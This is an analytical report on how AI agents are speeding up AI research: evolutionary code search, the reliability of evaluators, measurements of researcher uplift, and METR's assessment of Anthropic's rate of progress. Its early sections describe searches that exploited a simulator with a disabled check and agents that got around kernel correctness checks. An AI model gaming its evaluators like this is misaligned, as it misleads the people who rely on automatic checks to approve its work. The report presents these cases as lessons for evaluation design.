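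A score can replace those reviews only if it is quick to compute and trustworthy. A slow score holds back the search, however many ideas the model generates. *ArchAgent v2* (Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to design prefetchers, which guess what data a processor will need next. Testing one change in the simulator could take 12 hours or more. After two months the system beat the winner of a 2026 design competition, but only by 0.3%. It gained little on processors with several cores, which are the slowest to simulate.

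Amazon's engineers ran into the same limit on real chips. They had over a thousand agents writing kernels at once, and early in the project the agents were queuing to test their work while the chips were only about 13% busy, because each agent kept a chip reserved while it did other things, such as compiling its code. After fixes, the system tested 3.6 times as many candidates per hour on the same chips. Qu and colleagues concluded that the rate of reliable measurements, not the number of agents, limits this kind of search. They have not yet tested this directly by varying the number of agents, but adding more would hardly have helped when agents were already queuing.

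Making a score faster to compute can also make it less reliable. Gupta and colleagues saved time by simulating fewer instructions, and some of the gains disappeared in longer simulations. They also compiled the simulator in a faster mode that removed one of its internal checks. The search then found a cache policy that seemed to beat the best known one by 3% to 4%. When this policy did not store certain data in the cache, the data vanished from the simulation, which left the simulated chip with less work, whereas a real chip that did this would lose its users' data.

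Amazon's agents found loopholes too. For roughly the first third of one search, the kernels contained a short timing test that chose the fastest method on the spot. The engineers counted this as cheating and later banned it. They kept official benchmark scores away from the agents and ran every correctness check outside the model. These precautions worked well, since the benchmark's site marked all 235 final kernels as correct. But the engineers had to add some of the checks during the run, after the agents had found ways around the earlier ones.

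People still check AlphaEvolve's final design. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes using AlphaEvolve on code that computes with encrypted data, where a subtle error could expose secrets. In 24 hours on 100 TPUs, AlphaEvolve made one key operation 2.5 times as fast as the best version by human engineers. A programmer reviews the winning code before it enters the library, because nobody has found a way to check automatically that the new code does the same thing as the old. This review takes little effort when there is one program to read, but it is much weaker when the program is long. The median Amazon kernel has about 7,000 lines, more than a person can properly audit at the speed the agents write them, so the people who approve a release have to rely heavily on the automatic checks.

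Much of AI research has no such score. A test on one chip can show within minutes whether a new kernel is faster and still gives the right answers. Testing whether a new kind of training data makes a model more capable may require training the model, and a gain at small scale may disappear at full scale. Novikov and colleagues say that tasks needing manual experiments are outside AlphaEvolve's scope.

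Meta's two systems for its advertising models require different amounts of human involvement. Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) proposes and runs experiments that last days or weeks, and people oversee the key strategic decisions. KernelEvolve writes kernels for the same models with less human involvement. An engineer specifies the operation, the chip and the performance goal, and the system returns a tested kernel.

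### How much of the gain comes from the search?

If the evaluator matters this much, the people who write it may deserve a good deal of the credit given to AlphaEvolve. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this on nine of the mathematical problems from Google's paper. They compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same type, with two very simple methods. One asked a Gemini model for many programs and kept the best. The other also showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully.

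With a budget of $20 per problem, the second method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems. It also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four, although Google had probably spent much more. Changing the problem made a bigger difference than changing the method. On one problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem to let the search consider more kinds of solution, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

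Novikov and colleagues had found that AlphaEvolve did much worse when they made it start from the original program every time. The two findings are compatible, because a model can benefit from seeing earlier attempts even if an elaborate way of choosing them adds little. Both studies used mathematical problems, so the result may not fully apply to data centres, though there too a person probably decides what the search is allowed to change.

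In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems and programming contests. About 30% of the lines of code that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same search. Much of the apparent invention came from tuning numbers such as thresholds and step sizes. When the researchers took a program from the middle of a run and adjusted these numbers with an ordinary optimisation tool, 24 trials were enough to match or beat the run's best program in 13 of 15 cases.

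Google's engineers have sometimes divided the work in the same way. *Magellan* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve Google's compiler. The agent wrote the general form of a rule, and in some experiments a conventional tuning program filled in the numbers.

Pelleriti and colleagues also found overfitting, where a program does well on the tests it can see and worse on hidden ones. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the contest problems. Overfitting is less of a concern for Google's infrastructure results, because the Borg formula and the Gemini kernel both had to work on data that the search had not used. The Borg result also held up in production.

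### Copies of the method

The search loop is easy to copy. Less than three weeks after Google announced AlphaEvolve, the programmer Asankhaya Sharma released OpenEvolve, an open-source version based on the published description. Outside researchers have since used it to make discoveries. For example, *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used a system built on OpenEvolve to improve results on a problem about matrices.

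Large companies have built their own versions of AlphaEvolve, and Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) reports bigger gains than Google has. Meta needs kernels for thousands of combinations of model, operation and chip, and a human expert takes two to eight weeks to optimise one operation for one type of chip. KernelEvolve does it in hours. It can also write code for Meta's own chips, which no public model has been trained on, by adding the relevant parts of their manuals to the prompt. An automatic check compares each kernel's output bit by bit with that of a reference version.

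KernelEvolve let one model that chooses advertisements handle over 60% more requests on Nvidia chips, and another train over 25% faster on Meta's own chips. The first model already used standard optimised libraries, so the baseline was reasonable. The paper's figure of up to 17 times is less informative because it compares the kernels with basic versions in PyTorch, a common programming framework. Advertising models also use many unusual operations that the standard libraries don't cover. Google's experts had already spent a long time on the Gemini kernel, so there was less room for improvement. Anthropic gave a similar warning about its own speed test.

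Google made AlphaEvolve generally available on Google Cloud on 9 July 2026. Customers supply a starting program and an evaluator, which can run on their own machines. Klarna used it to double the training speed of its model, compared with the 1% gain Google had reported for Gemini. The software company JetBrains used it to speed up its programming tools, and its director of engineering says that engineers are still responsible for the benchmark, the review and the decision to release.

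## How much faster do agents make a researcher?

Researcher uplift is much harder to measure than the speedup of Google's Gemini kernel, which a program could time. Evaluators have run controlled trials, companies have surveyed their staff, and outsiders have estimated uplift from the amount of code people write. The results range from a slowdown in early 2025 to a claimed twelvefold gain in autumn 2026.

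### Trials with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised controlled trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks their project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task, so a difference in the results probably comes from the AI. The 246 tasks took two hours on average, and when the developers could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

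Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts a 38% cut.

The trial's main strength was that the developers wrote their lists before the coin flip. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or finished changes, and AI can raise both without a real gain, for example by writing longer code that does the same thing. But the setting was hard for AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, the developers already knew the projects very well, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not hold elsewhere or with later models. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could have been tiny.

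Agents have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is out of date. The more lasting lesson is that self-reports can be unreliable, because skilled people misjudged the effect of AI on their own work by about 40 percentage points and got its direction wrong.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out no effect.

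Many developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, and some refused to take part in METR's study. Between 30% and 50% of those METR surveyed said they had withheld tasks from the study because they might have to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it.

A trial can miss a large gain from AI if developers withhold even a few tasks. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes two hours with AI and twenty without. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, so AI makes the developer 1.9 times as fast. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial finds no effect.

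METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some developers ran agents on one task while they worked on another, and could not say how long each had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. METR concluded that its figures were probably a lower bound, and only very weak evidence of how large the speed-up was. It was more confident that AI sped developers up, and wrote in its progress report that recent models caused "material acceleration".

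*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), found a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time, and 25% for the developer who gained most. The larger gain on tasks where developers expected one fits METR's worry about the tasks developers held back, but the gains were still modest on the tasks they did submit.

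METR is considering other designs, including shorter experiments with higher pay. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, so that nobody could withhold particular tasks from the experiment. But the developers who rely most on AI would be the most likely to refuse. Any of these designs would still mainly measure how much AI speeds up coding, unless the tasks included the rest of a researcher's job.

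### What Anthropic's staff report

Surveys are cheaper, and they can cover unreleased models and every part of the job. Anthropic's staff have reported larger gains over time:

| When | Who answered | Reported gain from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5 times as productive |
| Late 2025 | Fewer than 20 heavy users | Median 2 times, mean over 3 |
| February 2026 (Opus 4.6) | 16 staff | Mean about 2.5 times |
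| March 2026 (Mythos Preview) | 130 research staff | Median 4 times |
| Autumn 2026 (internal models) | Not published | About 12 times |

The first figure comes from Anthropic's study of its own staff, who said they used Claude in 60% of their work. The LessWrong user wunan reposted the second with much scepticism. The mean then fell when Anthropic surveyed staff about Opus 4.6, a better model, which shows how noisy such small samples are. Answers for Opus 4.6 ranged from 1.3 to 8 times, and without the answer of 8, the mean would have been about 2.2.

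Anthropic had also asked those 16 people whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticised this part of the survey. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same box as someone who put it at 49%. Anthropic told staff in the survey's first lines that it would use the results as a main input for ruling out a dangerous level of capability. It then contacted the five people who initially gave a higher answer to clarify what they meant. One never answered the question directly, but Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

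METR thought this design might lead people to understate what the model could do, whereas developers in the 2025 trial overestimated how much AI helped them. We therefore can't assume that every survey answer is too high by some fixed amount.

The March survey was much larger, and METR describes it as a poll on Slack, the company's chat system. Ryan Greenblatt's main objection, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, was that nobody outside the company could tell what "4×" meant. (Redwood Research is a nonprofit that works on AI safety.) Anthropic's system card for the model did not include the question or how long people had spent answering it. At least three meanings are possible, and the same person could give a different number for each:

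- AI might be as useful as making every employee four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt calls this serial labour acceleration, and it is the closest of the three to researcher uplift.
- AI might be as useful as having four times as many employees. This is worth much less, because a larger staff can't simply divide every problem among themselves.
- Last week's work might have taken four times as long without AI. This can be true even if much of that work was not worth doing.

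Greenblatt guessed that serial acceleration was about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone, but stressed having low confidence in these numbers. Greenblatt also thought well-informed Anthropic employees would put serial acceleration closer to 1.5 than to 4. These were an outsider's estimates, not measurements. Greenblatt said a real fourfold gain would cut the expected wait for fully automated coding from about four years to 1.3.

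METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, between February and April 2026 to test how much the wording matters. The median respondent said AI made tasks three times faster. METR also asked about the value of respondents' work, for example how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to hire to replace them. The median answers to three such questions were between 1.4 and 2.

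People can finish a task much faster without producing much more value, because AI changes which tasks they choose. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in twenty minutes that would have taken a week by hand, and truthfully report an enormous speed-up. But if the project hardly needed a dashboard, the researcher has gained little. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff reported their speed-ups this way, comparing the time their current tasks take with the time the same tasks would take without AI.

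In METR's survey, the value of AI was between a half and two thirds of the reported speed-up. If the same ratio held at Anthropic, a fourfold speed-up would mean about 1.9 to 2.7 times as much useful output. This correction is rough because METR recruited its respondents largely from GitHub, universities and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied.

METR's value figures may also be too high. Seven respondents answered ten times or more on at least two value questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR advises companies to survey managers and people who study productivity, who may judge the gains more cautiously. Greenblatt would rather survey a few employees who have thought hard about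 the definitions than a representative sample.

The twelvefold figure has the weakest support. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, attributed it to "informal self-reports from Anthropic staff" and gave neither the question asked nor the number of people who answered. Cotra, who works at METR, found it plausible because a simple calculation implies that the pace METR later found for Anthropic's models would require an uplift of around ten. That calculation depends on an assumption about how much computing power matters, and Cotra calls the result "very uncertain". Better models may well have helped the staff a lot between March and the autumn, but it is impossible to tell how much of the rise from 4 to 12 came from the models and how much from asking different people a different question.

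### Working backwards from the code

In July 2026, Kwa used the eightfold rise in merged code per engineer at Anthropic to estimate the speedup from agents. Because this estimate is based on output, it doesn't depend on people judging their own productivity.

Suppose that a researcher spent half of each week on code before AI and the other half on everything else, such as reading, planning and discussing results. Suppose also that AI does nothing for the other half. The simplest standard model in economics for output that needs two kinds of work is the Cobb-Douglas formula:

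Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Y is the researcher's total output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time the researcher spent on code before AI. C, N and Y all start at 1. If C rises to 8 while N stays at 1, and β is 0.5, Y rises to 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

This is higher than the speedup of about 1.8 that Amdahl's law gives for the same researcher, because the mix of work changes in Kwa's calculation. Code now takes little time to produce, so the researcher uses more of it for each idea, perhaps to run extra checks or try a variant that would once have taken a day. The extra code is less valuable than the original code but still has some value.

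How much it is worth depends on how well code can stand in for other work. Cobb-Douglas fixes this at a middling level. A more general formula, with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), allows it to vary:

Y = [β × C^ρ + (1−β) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The number σ measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. At zero they are like left and right shoes, and extra code is useless without more of the other work. At high values they are like butter and margarine. At exactly 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Nobody knows the right value for AI research, but Kwa found that it hardly matters:

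| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time on code after AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly depends on how well code substitutes for other work, because the total amount of code is already known. If code is a poor substitute, researchers move their time away from coding once they have enough code. They could then have produced eight times as much only if AI made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive, which would free up a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of the week coding. Eight times as much code then requires a much smaller speed-up per hour, but the speed-up applies to more hours, which nearly makes up the difference.

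They cancel almost exactly partly by luck. In Kwa's algebra, small changes in σ around 1 have no effect on uplift when code output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and 8 is close to that. If output had risen twentyfold, the same formulas would give an uplift of about 3.4 at σ = 0.5 and 6.0 at σ = 2. The method will become less precise if code output keeps growing.

The share of time spent on code matters much more. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median answer from people he had asked, and called it very uncertain. If researchers had spent only a third of their time on code, the Cobb-Douglas formula would give an uplift of 2. The eightfold figure also covers everyone at Anthropic who contributes code, including people who build products, so it may not be accurate for researchers.

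### What the extra code is worth

Kwa's result weights every line of code equally, but AI probably speeds up simple, low-stakes code more than code where a mistake would be serious. When Kwa allowed for this, the estimate fell to between 2.3 and 2.7.

AI also tends to write more lines for the same function. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their finished code was about 1.83 times as long when they could use it. Dividing the 8-fold increase in code by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code after adjusting for length, and an uplift of about 2. This correction is uncertain, because the interval around 1.83 ran from 1.22 to 2.57 and the models have changed since then.

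Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase. In late 2025, when AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code, code per person was 2.5 times the old level. It rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. Newer models don't write much wordier code than earlier ones, so most of this later growth probably reflects more functions rather than longer ones. But code could become more bloated as people stop reading it.

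Some of the extra functions may be of little use. Kwa saw colleagues at METR build a diagram of every dependency in a project, and redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Some of Anthropic's extra code probably exists only to keep track of other code. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that employees were building tools to monitor their agents, which were producing more than the employees could read. Such tools may be necessary, but they are partly overhead from using agents.

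One of Kwa's colleagues suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of the rest might have very little value. That would leave about 2.7 times as much useful code and an uplift of about 1.6. Kwa thinks such a large discount is unlikely, but nobody has published a measurement that would settle the question.

People may also write more code than is good for their research because they enjoy it. The CES calculation treats how researchers spend their time as evidence of what is valuable, which would be misleading if they were coding for fun. For example, suppose a researcher went from spending half the week on code to three quarters of it, only because they enjoyed it, and produced eight times as much code. Their other work would fall by half, and Cobb-Douglas would give an output of (8 × 0.5)^0.5 = 2 times the original. Kwa expects this distortion to grow as agents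 improve.

Correcting other errors raises the estimate. Kwa assumed that AI gives no help outside coding. If it made the rest of the job just 1.3 times as productive, the original estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Wilmers and colleagues found that the same employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools, so hiring different people does not explain the whole increase. Overall, Kwa's best guess was an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone.

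### A likely range

The evidence best supports an uplift of about 2 to 3 for a typical researcher at Anthropic in mid-2026. The March survey points to this range after a discount for low-value tasks, and so does the code estimate after a correction for wordiness. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both methods use Anthropic's own data and a lot of quick, unimportant work could inflate both.

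The trials can't confirm the size of the gain, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI tend to drop out. They do suggest that a slowdown like the one in 2025 is unlikely today, and they are a good reason to be skeptical of the raw fourfold figure.

Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 was reasonable in April but now looks too low. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, whereas METR's November estimate for Anthropic was roughly a doubling, mostly because of AI. Progress also depends on things other than researchers' work, so their own uplift by then was probably well above 2. It could have been much higher, but an informal report of 12 is not enough evidence to say so.

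Researchers outside Anthropic are gaining from AI too. Most of METR's 349 respondents worked elsewhere, and respondents already reported producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI. Researchers at rival developers have probably gained at least that much. If Anthropic's uplift is 2.5 times and a rival's is 2 times, Anthropic's researchers have gained only 25% relative to the rival's.

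## Are models improving faster as a result?

A researcher who gets two or three times as much done will not necessarily improve the next model any faster. The extra experiments may fail, be delayed by a shortage of chips, or produce gains too small to keep. Finding out whether the extra work speeds up progress requires measuring models over time, including those the public cannot use. The best public attempt so far is METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic.

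### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the change came from AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also showed them separate figures for pre-training and reinforcement learning, and its forecasts for a future model.

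METR worked from records and interviews. As Brinsa notes, it neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on benchmark scores that Anthropic supplied. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion about the split.

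METR depends on donations and takes no payment for its work (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press), though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could cost it future access. Although these ties might have made the report generous to Anthropic, its result was awkward for the company, whose chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration.

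Most of the team concluded that, by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

### From test results to a slope

The part of this conclusion that METR could publish relies mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI designed the index to turn a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. A plain average would not work, because models take different sets of tests and some tests are much harder than others. The index instead estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. In a simple form, the formula is:

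expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. On an invented benchmark with D = 140 and a = 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 would score 50%, one at 160 about 88%, and one at 180 about 98%. The first 20-point increase in capability adds about 38 percentage points to the score, and the second adds only about 10. This flattening is called saturation, and METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. When a model is near the top of a benchmark, a few badly written questions can change its estimated capability a lot.

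To estimate a change of pace, METR plotted each model's AECI score against time. For unreleased models it used the date on which most Anthropic employees got access, which put them on the same timeline as the public ones. It then fitted a line that bends at a chosen date, T:

before T: score = s + b × t

after T: score = s + b × t + c × (t − T)

Here t is time in years, s is the starting level, b is the old pace in points per year, and c is the change in pace. The speed-up is (b + c) / b.

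Anthropic had published similar estimates in April 2026. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, the company's scores rose by 15.5 points a year before Claude Opus 4.5 and 28.8 points a year after it, a ratio of 1.86. METR, which had another half a year of models, dated the speedup to October 2025 and estimated a ratio of 1.9 for Anthropic, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

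### Bend or jump?

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 understates how uncertain the estimate is. It accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score, not for METR's choices about how to fit the line and which models to include.

The scores themselves are noisy. Epoch AI's public index gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. If AECI is roughly as noisy, the uncertainty in a single model's score is equivalent to about five months of Anthropic's progress at its old pace. Fitting a slope through a dozen or more models averages out much of this noise, but two or three models are too few to do so.

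The estimated speed-up can depend heavily on the choice of break point. In Anthropic's April data, moving the break by one model, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, raised the estimate from 1.86 to 4.28. Mythos Preview was then almost the only model after the break, and it scored about 8 points higher than Opus 4.6 had two months earlier, a gain that would previously have taken about six months. A trend line fitted to so few models mostly reflects the last one's score. METR's break point, October 2025, is earlier than both and safer, because a full year of models follows it.

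An analyst can also use the data to choose the shape of the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several shapes, including a straight line, a line with one bend and various curves. To decide whether to include a bend, it used a statistical score that rewards a close fit but penalises extra parameters. This prevents the analyst from picking a break point that gives a dramatic answer, although it helps little when there are few data points.

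In fitting a bent line, METR also assumed that progress changed speed without a sudden jump. Mythos Preview belonged to a new and larger family of models, so Anthropic might have made a one-time jump and then carried on at nearly its old pace. METR thought a lasting change was more plausible, largely because the newer unreleased models kept scoring above the old trend. On LessWrong, dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well.

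These alternatives could all describe the past year reasonably well, but they lead to different forecasts. If the old pace was about 15 points a year, a jump with no change in slope would mean another 15 points over the following year. A slope 1.63 times as steep would mean about 25 points, and METR's 1.9 about 29.

The unreleased models are less independent than they look. dprkay points out that two of them have the same dates as public models and suspects that each pair came from the same pre-trained model. The scores within each pair differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new pace. The two unreleased models' scores confirm the level of the trend line at those dates but provide little evidence about its slope.

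METR also tried different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. The index has no natural unit, so these assumptions affect how large the gap between two capable models appears. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and METR said that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR gave two possible explanations. The Anthropic-only analysis may have understated the company's earlier scores, in which case some of the measured acceleration is an error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so that including the rivals' models distorts the comparison. An estimate of 1.4 would be much less remarkable, but outsiders have little basis for choosing between these explanations.

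All these versions are also limited because benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, where reinforcement learning works best. METR called the link between AECI and wider real-world capability uncertain. Overall, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have probably been rising 1.4 to 2 times as fast as before.

### How much of the change is due to AI?

METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but said this judgement was substantially uncertain. To reach it, METR had to rule out or discount other causes.

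The most obvious of these is computing power. Anthropic trains each generation of models with more compute, and this alone makes them better. But steady growth in compute adds about the same number of points every year, so compute could explain the bend in October 2025 only if it had started to grow faster. METR saw the company's training data and was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, likewise takes it that growth in labour had sped up but growth in compute had not.

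METR's statement concerns training compute, so it doesn't rule out the possibility that a company sped up research by moving chips from one purpose to another. Anthropic could, for example, have given its capabilities researchers a larger share of the chips. The cancelled check might have shown whether it did.

Hiring may also explain the speed-up, and one researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. dprkay found that two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, and guessed that the number of capabilities researchers was growing by 1.5 to 2 times a year. As with compute, hiring matters here only if it had accelerated, and METR had the headcount data. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the change came from AI. One researcher favoured a non-AI factor as the explanation, but Anthropic redacted its name.

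The most serious rival explanation is that Anthropic benefited late from a technique that OpenAI had already used. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its public index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. After METR's assessment came out, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argued that the 2024 acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI's models, and that the pace of Anthropic's models did not roughly double until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's doubling, since the agents of 2024 were too weak, and nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's should need a different explanation.

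METR partly agrees. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before then, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Davidson also thinks some of the speed-up came from reinforcement learning making progress easier. METR's 80% figure applies only to October 2026, by which time it thought AI had become the main cause.

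The public scores so far can't show whether reinforcement learning or better agents caused the change, because a straight line after the bend is consistent with both. Future scores might show which it was. If reinforcement learning caused the change, Anthropic's pace should stay roughly constant, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If better agents caused it, the pace should keep rising as the agents improve. dprkay suspects that the speed-up was nearer 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently, which would favour the agent explanation, but this is a hypothesis about a few noisy points.

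If nostalgebraist is right, much of Anthropic's acceleration came from adopting a method its main rival already had. Anthropic's models could still be improving faster than OpenAI's, and nostalgebraist thinks they are, because they were improving slightly faster before either company sped up. But that gap would not be evidence that agents gave Anthropic an advantage.

Even if METR's 80% is right, AI has not doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. Suppose the 80% refers to the rise above the old pace. If the pace went from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI the pace would have been 1.18. The R&D speed-up from AI would then be 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6. The same calculation for METR's other estimates gives:

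| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Pace without AI's share | R&D speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.02 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.08 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 2.9 | 1.38 | 2.1 |

If AI's share were only 50%, the central figure would fall from 1.6 to 1.3. Both figures are far below the twelvefold gain that staff reported in informal Slack emoji polls. A large gap is unsurprising because researchers' labour is only one input to progress, along with chips.

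The interviews give some idea of how AI produced the gain. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI working alone could not yet contribute anything very important to the central stages of training, although researchers saw early hints that it soon might. So most of the acceleration METR measured came from people working with AI, and the measurement provides no direct evidence about what would happen if Anthropic removed its human gates.

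### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR could say where Anthropic had done so. METR shared its broad conclusions freely but could not describe key intermediate measures of progress, its estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better Anthropic's methods had become for a given amount of compute), or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the full version, notes that the public version also leaves out the reasons for thinking AI was the main cause.

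As a result, readers can examine the weakest evidence, the AECI graph, but not the strongest. They can redraw the graph, as dprkay did, and see that it is consistent with anything from a small change to a near tripling. They can't examine the evidence that led METR to prefer a figure near 2 or to attribute 80% of the increase to AI. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

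Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That is probably right, since METR called the redacted evidence the most informative. But METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it too. The redacted evidence therefore probably supports the conclusion without proving it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said that he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them, saying the redacted details could help other labs go faster.

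### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic has had to estimate the same quantity for its safety policy, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Its February 2026 risk report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. Later information, including METR's own tests, persuaded it that the model could not do research in key areas. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of Anthropic's case, such as its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, was not public.

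METR also objected that the February argument overlooked a simpler danger, that AI might speed up research substantially long before it could do the whole job. Anthropic's current threshold, in a policy that took effect in July, does cover partial automation. According to Cotra, Anthropic considers the threshold met when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs.

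Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, was the first under the new threshold. Publicly, the company still estimated the speed-up as less than twofold, but it was less confident in that judgement than before because its most concrete tests were saturating, according to Benzinga (2026). In the private version, Anthropic thought its central estimate of just under twofold was more likely too high than too low, though it did not rule out a doubling.

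METR, which read both versions of Anthropic's Risk Report, calculated from numbers in the private one that a leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

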